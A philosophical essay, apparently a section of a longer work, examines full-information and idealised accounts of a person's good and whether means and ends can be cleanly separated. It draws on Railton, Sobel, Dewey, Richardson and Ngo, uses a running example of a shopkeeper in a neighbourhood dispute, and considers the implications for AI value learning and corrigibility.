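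Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises this problem using choices between very different lives, such as a religious life and a secular one, or a life in the arts and a life in business. Whichever life we choose, we will come to value some of what it contains, so it is hard to know how to compare the loves and hates of the different people we might become. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of the article, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A judgement doesn't gain that connection merely because a better-informed version of the person makes it.

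Railton can hardly reject the requirement, since he set a similar one himself. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* quotes his remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if it failed to engage that person in any way. The dispute is over whether his adviser can meet the requirement. Asking Dana-Plus to imagine being in Dana's place helps, because she must then consider Dana's tastes and tiredness, but she still weighs them by her own concerns. Railton admits in a footnote that it may be psychologically impossible for A+ to set his present desires entirely aside. He says that giving someone the knowledge to assess her interests may disturb what we hoped to measure, and he calls for something like the corrections scientists make when an instrument affects its own readings.

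Rosati also complains, as Beaulieu reports in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that full-information theories identify a person with her current set of motives and so can't properly deal with the question of what kind of person to be. Dana may admire forgiving people and hope to become one, although little in her present temperament is forgiving. An adviser who considered only her temperament would miss that hope. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motives, and an adviser should count them.

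That seems a good but incomplete answer. It takes account of Dana's admiration for forgiveness as well as her anger, but the adviser still doesn't know how much weight to give each. And if Dana-Plus came to care mainly about something Dana has no concept of, adding Dana's ideals to the starting point wouldn't close the gap between their values.

Dana may also find it hard to follow the advice. Suppose Dana-Plus knows that Dana would be happier if she took up the rival group's cause. Dana has no good reason to do this on present evidence, and advice to do it would sound like a trick. We could restrict Dana-Plus to recommendations whose grounds she could explain to Dana, which would keep her closer to Dana's own outlook. But this might exclude some things that would be good for Dana, only because nobody could explain them to her.

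### Can one mind compare all those lives?

David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare several lives properly, he thought, she would need to know what living each one is like. But some lives feel the way they do partly because the person living them doesn't know certain things. An adviser who remembers every possible feud can't simply take on the ease of someone who has never heard of the street plan.

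Sobel considered two ways to avoid this problem. In the first, the adviser experiences the lives one after another and remembers each as she goes. The earlier lives then affect how she experiences the later ones, since ten years of peace with the rivals will feel different after ten years of fighting them. In the second, she forgets each life before she begins the next and recovers all her memories at the end. She experiences each life fresh, but her judgement of them afterwards still depends on her character. She may remember her triumph over the rivals with disgust if she is peaceable, or the friendly years as dull if she is combative. Sobel doubted that we have any reason to treat either verdict as authoritative.

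This is a strong objection to a theory that defines Dana's good by ranking every life open to her. It is much less damaging if we only want to know whether she would still want her rivals beaten if the café were safe, because she can find that out without living all those lives. Railton makes a similar point in his own defence, that we think there are fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if her beliefs changed in limited ways. Lonnie, for instance, needs to learn only one fact about milk.

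### Which better-informed Dana?

Railton then tries to get from these limited changes to the full A+. He suggests that we could add beliefs one at a time and follow the desires as they change. This works only if the order in which we add them doesn't affect the final desires, a condition he calls "a big 'if'".

An invented example shows how the order of the same experiences could affect a person's final attitude. Dana's regard for the rivals starts at 0. Reading their private letters, in which they sneer at shopkeepers, would lower it by 3. Meeting them for dinner would raise it by 4, but only if her regard hasn't already fallen below −2, because by then she wouldn't listen to them. If she reads the letters first, her regard falls to −3 and the dinner doesn't change it. If she has dinner first, her regard rises to 4, then the letters lower it to 1, so she ends up rather liking the rivals.

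Second, Railton suggests that people with more similar beliefs also tend to have more similar desires, so if full information determined all of A+'s beliefs, it might largely determine his desires. He flags this as another big "if". Dana and the leader of the rival group could agree on every fact about the street and still want opposite outcomes, because each cares about what the outcome would do for people on their own side.

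A defender of idealisation may answer that some orders and conditions are better than others. That answer requires a standard for judging them, and none of the three obvious sources for one is entirely satisfactory.

Full information may not settle what Dana values, though it seems like a neutral standard. Even with all the facts, she may still be torn between loyalty to her neighbours and a wish for a quiet life, and the facts don't tell her how to choose. If the designers add that she should also be calm or empathetic, they are making a value judgement of their own, as they would by leaving anger out of Christiano's simulation.

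We could instead let Dana choose the conditions under which she reflects, but her answer may depend on her mood when we ask, as Fred's would if he were angry. Her choice could also be a mistake. If she insisted on reflecting only with people who already hate the group, we might object that she wouldn't choose this if she had thought about it more.

That objection leads to the last possibility, using the conditions an idealised Dana would choose. But we can't ask her until we know how to idealise her. We could accept any procedure that is approved by the person it produces, but that test is too easy to pass. A year in a sect, for example, might convince Dana that spending a year in one is the best preparation for thinking clearly.

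Some idealisations may still be better than others. If nearly all reasonable versions of the procedure produced a Dana who had lost interest in the vote, we could be fairly confident that a better-informed Dana would lose interest, even without knowing which version is best. If they divided evenly on whether she forgives the group, we would learn that her present values don't settle the matter. Railton accepts a mild form of this. He allows that an adviser may find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case more than one thing is best for the person. But an AI that had to act on a single answer would be choosing for Dana, however carefully it had extrapolated her values.

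### Two ways to get it wrong

An extrapolation of Dana's wishes could keep a hostility that would have passed within a month. It could also delete a commitment that is really hers, just because the commitment began in a quarrel or looks ugly to the procedure's designers. Reducing the risk of one error often raises the risk of the other. A longer cooling-off period, for example, will remove more passing anger but may also weaken someone's resolve to resist a real injustice.

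How sure we should be before removing a wish depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that the hostility is passing, K the cost of keeping a passing hostility, and D the cost of deleting a real commitment. Keeping the wish has an expected cost of p × K, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Removal is therefore better only if

p > D / (K + D)

If deleting a real commitment and keeping a passing hostility are equally bad errors, deleting the hostility is justified when p, the probability that it is passing, is above 0.5. If deleting a real commitment is four times as bad, p has to be above 0.8. If keeping a passing hostility is four times as bad, because an AI would act on it at once and ruin the rivals for good, p only has to be above 0.2.

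The rivals suffer most if the AI keeps a hostility that Dana would soon have lost, while Dana suffers most if it takes away something she stood for. An adviser who considers only Dana's good will tend to set K too low. Either error does less harm if the decision can wait or be reversed later. In a dispute over a council vote, it is therefore often better to do nothing drastic and ask her again.

Yudkowsky would give people very little room to discount one another's stated values. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people are too unreliable at extrapolating one another's wishes and have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He notes that society recognises some dangerous exceptions,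 such as between parents and children.

If a friend shows Dana the new figures and explains why the campaign no longer makes sense, and she understands him and says no, he should stop. He may still be right about what she would want in five years, but he should not act on that belief in her name, because a friend who feels certain about her deeper wishes is a poor judge of whether he is right about them.

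Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a very powerful AI. He imagines giving Fred a genie that will warn him if a wish is dangerous but will grant it anyway if he indignantly orders it to stop arguing. He doesn't think this would help Fred, and sees little moral difference between killing someone with a genie and killing him with a bullet. An AI that could predict Fred reliably would also lack one of the two reasons for deferring to him, and might lack the other, depending on how people had built it. Until someone can show that a particular system lacks both reasons, Yudkowsky's case against overriding a friend seems to apply to that system too.

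### What happens when real people think it over

Researchers can't interview Dana-Plus, but they have given ordinary people more information and better conditions for discussion than those people usually get. In September 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues ran an experiment called America in One Room. They brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, including immigration and health care. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups with moderators and put questions to experts. Both the participants and a control group that did not attend answered the same survey questions.

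Fishkin and his colleagues reported that the participants' policy views changed greatly, bringing Democrats and Republicans closer together, and that hostility between the two parties fell by a large amount. About a year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and in how they voted. The researchers attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement. The follow-up shows that a weekend of discussion can have lasting effects, but people can stay more engaged in politics without keeping every opinion they held when the weekend ended.

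The control group makes it unlikely that national events alone caused the changes, but it doesn't show which part of the weekend did. Besides receiving new facts, participants ate with their opponents, had moderators to keep the talk civil, and knew that researchers were interested in their views. Brandt would have excluded some of these influences from his therapy, while Yudkowsky wanted an extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer. Sennett criticizes Brandt for taking only the purely factual elements from real therapies, and that criticism applies here too. If people change during a process that mixes facts with company and encouragement, we can't infer that the facts alone would have changed them.

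Even a clear result about the facts wouldn't reveal anyone's terminal values, because most policy views, such as views on banning guns, are about means. A voter who wants less immigration because she thinks it lowers wages may change her mind if an expert persuades her that it doesn't, while caring about wages as much as before.

Her feelings towards the other party are harder to interpret. She may have disliked its supporters because she thought they didn't care about people like her, in which case the dislike depended on that belief and disappeared with it. Or she may have met three of them and become fond of them, which would give her an end she didn't have on the Thursday. She might also have been in a cooperative frame of mind, like the people whom Fisher and colleagues told to learn from each other. An aim that a person has only during a well-run conference is as momentary as one she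 has only in a fight.

We could learn more by removing the reason for the change. Suppose Dana spent such a weekend with the rivals, learned that the café was safe under their plan, and came home wishing them well. A month later she hears that the figures were wrong and the café will close. If her hostility returns in full, it was probably about the café from the start. If she still wants to save the café but no longer wants to see these people humiliated, the weekend changed something besides her beliefs. She may not be able to tell whether she stopped wanting to humiliate them or never really wanted to.

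## Is there a clear line between means and ends?

If Dana can't say whether she ever really wanted the rivals humiliated, she may have forgotten, or there may never have been a definite answer. Brandt's therapy, the interviewer's dilemmas and the AI that fits a reward function to her choices all depend on there being a definite answer, even if it is hard to find. Several philosophers and AI researchers doubt that there is one. A few of them doubt the distinction between means and ends itself, but more of them doubt only that people have a finished list of things they want for their own sake.

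### Burning down the house for roast pork

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey attacked the idea of ends fixed in advance. He borrowed a story from the essayist Charles Lamb, in which a house burns down with pigs inside. The owners burn their fingers touching the pigs, put their fingers in their mouths and like the taste. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, shut pigs in it and set it on fire. Dewey argued that this would be sensible if the value of an end didn't depend on what it took to get there, because they want pork and they get it. It seems absurd because we judge the pork and the burnt house together.

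On Dewey's account, people form an end when something is wrong and they want to fix it. As they find out what this would take, they may change their aim. Once they reach an end, it becomes one of the conditions for whatever they do next, so it is also a means.

A defender of fixed ends can answer with Yudkowsky's decision system, where an outcome includes everything that happens. Suppose roast pork is worth 1 to the family and a house is worth 50. Burning the house to roast the pig gives them 1 − 50 = −49, while roasting it over a fire in the yard gives them 1. Once they notice the loss, they should stop burning houses, but pork is worth as much to them as before, so their ends haven't changed.

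That deals with the pork, but sometimes what a person would have to do to reach an end changes whether she wants it. Suppose Dana could defeat the plan only by publishing a private letter from one of the rivals, an old school friend. She may decide that victory isn't worth it, or she may be so appalled at what she was about to do that she no longer wants to win. We could tell which from her reaction if the group's funding collapsed the next day. She would be delighted if she had objected only to publishing the letter, but she wouldn't much care if her end had changed. The decision system can describe Dana before or after the change, but it takes her utilities as given and so can't explain the change itself.

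Dewey still distinguishes means from ends within any one plan, where he can say which of Dana's actions serve which of her aims. But he denies that anything is an end permanently and apart from its means. An interviewer who agreed with him would tell Dana what each aim is likely to require, instead of asking what she wants regardless of what it takes. The interviewer would ask again once she had begun to meet those requirements, and would record them along with the aim.

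### What would a good street be like?

Aristotle held that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor doesn't ask whether to heal, only how. Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a 1962 paper, *Deliberation Is of Ends*, and Henry Richardson developed a similar view in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Both hold that people who deliberate are often making a vague end definite rather than looking for a way to reach a clear one.

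Richardson calls this *specification*. Roughly, a new end specifies an old one if every way of achieving the new end would also achieve the old one, and the new end adds some detail, such as where, how or for whom. Dana wants a good street, which could be a quiet street of small shops or a lively one that stays open late. These are versions of a good street, not causes of one in the way that a longer lease might cause her shop to survive. She may favour neither until she thinks about it. Richardson would have her look for the version that fits best with everything else she cares about.

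Dana may have preferred one version all along and only needed to find the words. If she would choose the quiet street no matter which version an interviewer described first, she probably had some leaning towards it. But if she would choose whichever came first, the interview created the preference.

Both sides in a dispute may want a good street but disagree about whether a good street is quiet or lively. Evidence about consequences couldn't settle that disagreement, though it might settle the argument about guns and crime. Still, the two sides needn't have opposed terminal goals. If they share a vague end and have specified it differently, they may be able to find a version that both would accept without giving up anything they valued before the quarrel began.

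Kolnai and Richardson keep means and ends distinct, because specifying an end isn't a way of causing it. But they deny that all of a person's ends are definite before deliberation. An interviewer should therefore be willing to record "a good street" as Dana's end, leave it vague, and list the versions she would accept. If she chooses one during the interview, he should note that she chose it there. Extrapolating what she would want if she only knew more facts may never make the end definite, and it would be wrong to let an AI fill in the details and call them her wishes.

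### Is standing by the neighbours a means to loyalty?

Suppose Dana goes to every campaign meeting to support the café owner next door, and says she does it because she wants to be loyal. This has the form of a means and an end, but standing by a neighbour in trouble is an instance of loyalty, not a step that leads to it later.

Philosophers often use "means" broadly enough to cover this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes meeting a precondition, such as registering for a conference, and preventing an obstacle, such as getting vaccinated against an illness that would interrupt the school year. The broad usage does little harm if we only want to know what Dana has reason to do, but it is misleading about what she would accept instead. If she goes to the meetings only to save the café, she could pay a better speaker to go in her place. If she goes out of loyalty, a paid speaker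 won't do, although lending the owner money might. And if the café closes anyway, she will have wasted her evenings only if she went just to save it.

An interviewer can't test this by asking people to imagine an action without its consequences. He can ask Dana whether she would still go if it didn't help the café, but not whether she would still stand by her neighbour if that weren't loyal, because nobody can imagine standing by a neighbour without being loyal.

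Loyalty is also hard to value by adding up outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the reason for an action might be that it honours something of value, even though the action doesn't help to bring that thing about. Suppose ten other neighbours would be shocked into supporting the café owner if Dana deserted him. If she wanted as much loyalty on the street as possible, she would have reason to desert him, since he would lose one supporter and gain ten, but few loyal people would see it that way.

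The decision system can handle this if the outcome includes Dana's conduct, so that "Dana stands by him" has its own utility. This is a good reply, but it makes outcomes harder for an AI to describe, because whether Dana's presence at a meeting is loyal depends on what she promised and to whom. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an ordinary reward function scores one state at a time, so it can't easily express a desire to keep a promise unless its designers build the relevant history into each state.

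Dana's wish for the rivals to lose may be part of her loyalty too, since someone who came to every meeting but didn't mind whether the neighbours won would be an odd ally. If it is part of her loyalty, the wish should last only as long as the quarrel is theirs. If the café owner makes peace with the group and Dana still wants it beaten, loyalty no longer explains why. Loyalty also doesn't seem to require wanting the rivals humiliated, only wanting them not to get their way.

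The argument from parts is compatible with a distinction between means and ends, but it shows that asking "why?" can blur the distinction, because people give the same kind of answer whether something is part of an end or a cause of it. Interviewers should also ask whether anything else would do instead. An AI that mistook Dana's evenings for a mere means might look for an easier substitute, such as sending the café owner encouraging messages in her name. This reverses the error that Marklund and colleagues studied, since the AI would be treating part of an end as only a means to it.

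### Genes that came first

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks the distinction is confused. He imagines sorting genes into instrumental and terminal ones from the perspective of evolution. Instrumental genes would produce traits that help an organism reproduce, while terminal genes would be the payload, passed on for their own sake.

Ngo says there are no terminal genes. We might call a plant's chlorophyll genes terminal because they very rarely change and, as we would then predict, its other genes evolve in whatever ways best pass them on. Ngo's explanation is that some genes evolved first, and selection then favoured later genes that worked well with them. Evolution could in principle replace the early genes, but that would be hard without breaking everything that has come to depend on them.

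Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. People begin with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them. Some of these strategies become values themselves, and people then find strategies for achieving those. This resembles Allport's functional autonomy, but Ngo uses the idea to explain the structure of people's goals in general. He suggests describing that structure by which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal.

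If he is right, Dana's wish to beat the rivals might survive many dilemmas because, after two years of campaigning, her friendships, her Thursday evenings and her standing on the street may all depend on it. Its persistence would then show that the wish is hard to remove, but not that she wants to beat the rivals for its own sake.

The best reply in the discussion that followed is that wanting something as a means depends on believing that it serves the end. Someone who eats spinach only for her health may stop if she learns that it isn't healthy, but someone who likes the taste doesn't depend on that belief. People also go on wanting chocolate when they have good reason not to eat it. This difference is what lets Fred's helper give him box B, but the analogy leaves it out because genes don't have beliefs.

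Another reader objected that Ngo's account makes false predictions if it is the full explanation. Many people do a job for years without growing to love it, and many love something the first time they try it, even with no particular purpose in mind.

A more sympathetic reply compares goals to the staff of a growing organisation. The founders hire people, who then hire others. Managers usually fire anyone who stops being useful, but some employees are hard to fire, and the staff may end up pushing the founders around. On this view, if the founders would press a button that kept the organisation to its original purposes at no cost, the sharp distinction may describe what people would move towards as they became more rational, even if hardly anyone is there yet. Ngo partly anticipates this in his original argument. He says the distinction is needed mainly to describe someone who has already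 changed her goals to make it sharper, which makes it a self-fulfilling prophecy.

But perhaps nobody could build such a button. One defence of Ngo's view is that a mind can't take on a new goal without making it terminal to some extent, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. A critic replied that in many small cases we can work out what to do directly from an existing goal, without adopting a new one, and asked why larger plans should be different. The participants didn't settle the question.

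Another response, *managed vs unmanaged agency*, is that some parts of a mind manage others more closely, and a closely managed part looks like an instrument. This makes the difference between means and ends a matter of degree. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone, so they must be managing that sub-goal closely. Dana hasn't checked her wish for the rivals' defeat against its original purpose for months, so she is managing it loosely, if at all.

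Ngo comes closest to denying the distinction, but he still relies on it when he says that new values began as strategies for achieving old ones. An interviewer who accepted his account would ask Dana what else in her life would have to change if she gave up the campaign, and whether anything could take its place. Where her goals conflict, Ngo would look for a compromise goal that keeps the most important parts of each. But the interviewer should still ask what Dana believes the defeat would achieve, because the reply about spinach holds however her wish arose.

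### Preferences made for the occasion

Dana could have stable ends but no stable preference about what to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. They call preference a *thin* concept, because we can know that someone ranks one option above another without knowing why. Concepts such as health and honesty are *thick*, because calling someone healthy or honest both describes and evaluates them.

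In their model, a person first evaluates the options separately by each value that bears on the choice. She then *commensurates* those values, which means weighing them against each other to produce a ranking where she can. Finally, she decides what to do. Suppose the rivals offer Dana a compromise, and she scores her options out of 10:

| Value | Fight on | Accept the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to her neighbours | 8 | 3 |
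| A quiet life | 2 | 7 |

If she gives loyalty a weight of w and a quiet life a weight of 1 − w, fighting on scores 2 + 6w and accepting scores 7 − 4w, so she should fight on if w is above 0.5. One evening, just after she leaves the café owner's kitchen, w may be 0.6, and fighting on scores higher, 5.6 to 4.6. On another evening, after a week of bad sleep, w may be 0.4, and accepting scores higher, 5.4 to 4.4. Her ends are the same on both evenings, and she hasn't learned anything new about the street.

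Dana may also be unable to give the two values any weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good, which they call a *preferential gap*. A small bonus can distinguish a gap from a tie. If Dana's two options were tied, an extra ten pounds for accepting the offer would make her accept it, but if there is a gap, ten pounds probably won't change her decision.

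Extrapolation could still help, because more knowledge could correct the scores, and sometimes that would settle the choice. If Dana learned that her neighbours were exhausted and would be relieved to settle, accepting might score 8 for loyalty, the same as fighting on. Accepting would then be as good by one value and better by the other, so the weights wouldn't matter. But if more knowledge left the original scores unchanged, the extrapolation may show only that Dana has two values and no fixed rate of exchange between them. It could predict what she would choose in a given setting, but whoever picked the setting would be helping to make the choice.

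A defender of terminal goals can accept nearly all of this. Dana may have valued both loyalty and quiet for their own sake since childhood, even if she ranks them differently on different evenings. The view therefore keeps means and ends distinct, and rules out only a complete ranking of a person's ends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also don't treat every constructed preference as equally good evidence. They suggest modelling people as making reasonable use of limited time and thought, and giving more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation.

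They also cite work that explains habits as a way to avoid demanding planning when time is short. This suggests a way to test whether Dana campaigns out of such a habit: it should weaken when she has plenty of time to think and a lot depends on her decision. If she wants the defeat for its own sake, there is no particular reason to expect that wish to weaken under those conditions.

To learn Dana's preferences in a way that fits this model, an AI would have to ask her which values matter to her and how well each option serves each one, then let her say that she can't rank the options. The usual method, which makes people choose between two options, could record a preference that Dana formed only because she was asked.

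### The cake and the cocoa powder

People who question the line between means and ends mostly treat sub-goals and terminal goals as the same kind of thing. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that they differ in kind. They imagine someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. He doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But he has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a sub-goal, and while he pursues it he has to protect the oven, which he still needs, and avoid breaking the eggs as he rushes to the shop. His sub-goal comes with unstated limits, because he mustn't make the other steps towards the cake much harder.

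The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, which it credits to Ryan Millsap. Kenny has reason to bake both a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would achieve his sub-goal of baking a loaf, but it would use up all the flour, so he presumably has no reason to do it.

Wentworth and Lorell then imagine a restaurant where several chefs all want the business to succeed. A chef baking a cake doesn't know what customers will order next, so he avoids wasting ingredients and puts the eggs back where the others will find them. Since almost every dish needs clean plates and counter space, he keeps these available instead of seizing them for himself. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior has many of the properties that researchers want from a *corrigible* AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. They suggest building an AI that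 has no terminal goals and tries not to interfere with the sub-goals that most agents share.

The most direct objection is that the chefs cooperate because they share an end. Agents who know they share a goal will want to coordinate anyway, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that a chef devoted to the restaurant might willingly ruin a taxi driver in another city. They hope to extend the limits to strangers by protecting the resources that nearly everyone needs. But an agent still has to care whose goals it disturbs. One reader remembered a friend playing loud dance music in the woods at night. The others thought it harmless because no people were nearby, but he worried about the squirrels and pigeons.

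Another reader thought that competition between sub-goals was enough to explain the cake example. One end usually produces several sub-goals, none important enough to override the rest. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that sub-goals differ in kind from terminal goals. A baker with two terminal goals, a cake and a working oven, would look after the oven just as carefully as one who wanted it only to bake the cake.

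Limits on an AI's impact can also rule out useful actions. A head chef may need to close the restaurant for renovation, which stops everyone else's work for a month. And if an AI tells Dana that her shop is safe either way, it will spoil her plans for the petition. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) objects that such limits can't separate good advice from manipulation, because both change what people want, and a plain fact can change that a lot.

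Means and ends are even harder to tell apart when people are adversaries. Chefs leave the eggs where their colleagues can find them, but Dana keeps her list of supporters from her rivals and may book the only meeting hall so that they can't. She could do all this purely to save her shop, so hostile behaviour in a dispute is poor evidence that someone wants the other side to lose for its own sake.

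Wentworth and Lorell uphold the distinction more firmly than anyone else here, though their final proposal would do without terminal goals. They usefully suggest eliciting a person's goals by asking what she would refuse to do to get what she wants. On the original figures, Dana's shop has a 0.4 chance of surviving if the plan goes through. Suppose a noisy picket would certainly defeat the plan but drive away enough customers to cut the shop's chance to 0.3. If she cares only about the shop, she should refuse to picket, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. If she also values the defeat at 0.2 for its own sake, the picket is worth 0.5 to her and she should go ahead. Agreeing to picket would tell us more than refusing, because she would also refuse if she valued the defeat for its own sake at only 0.05.
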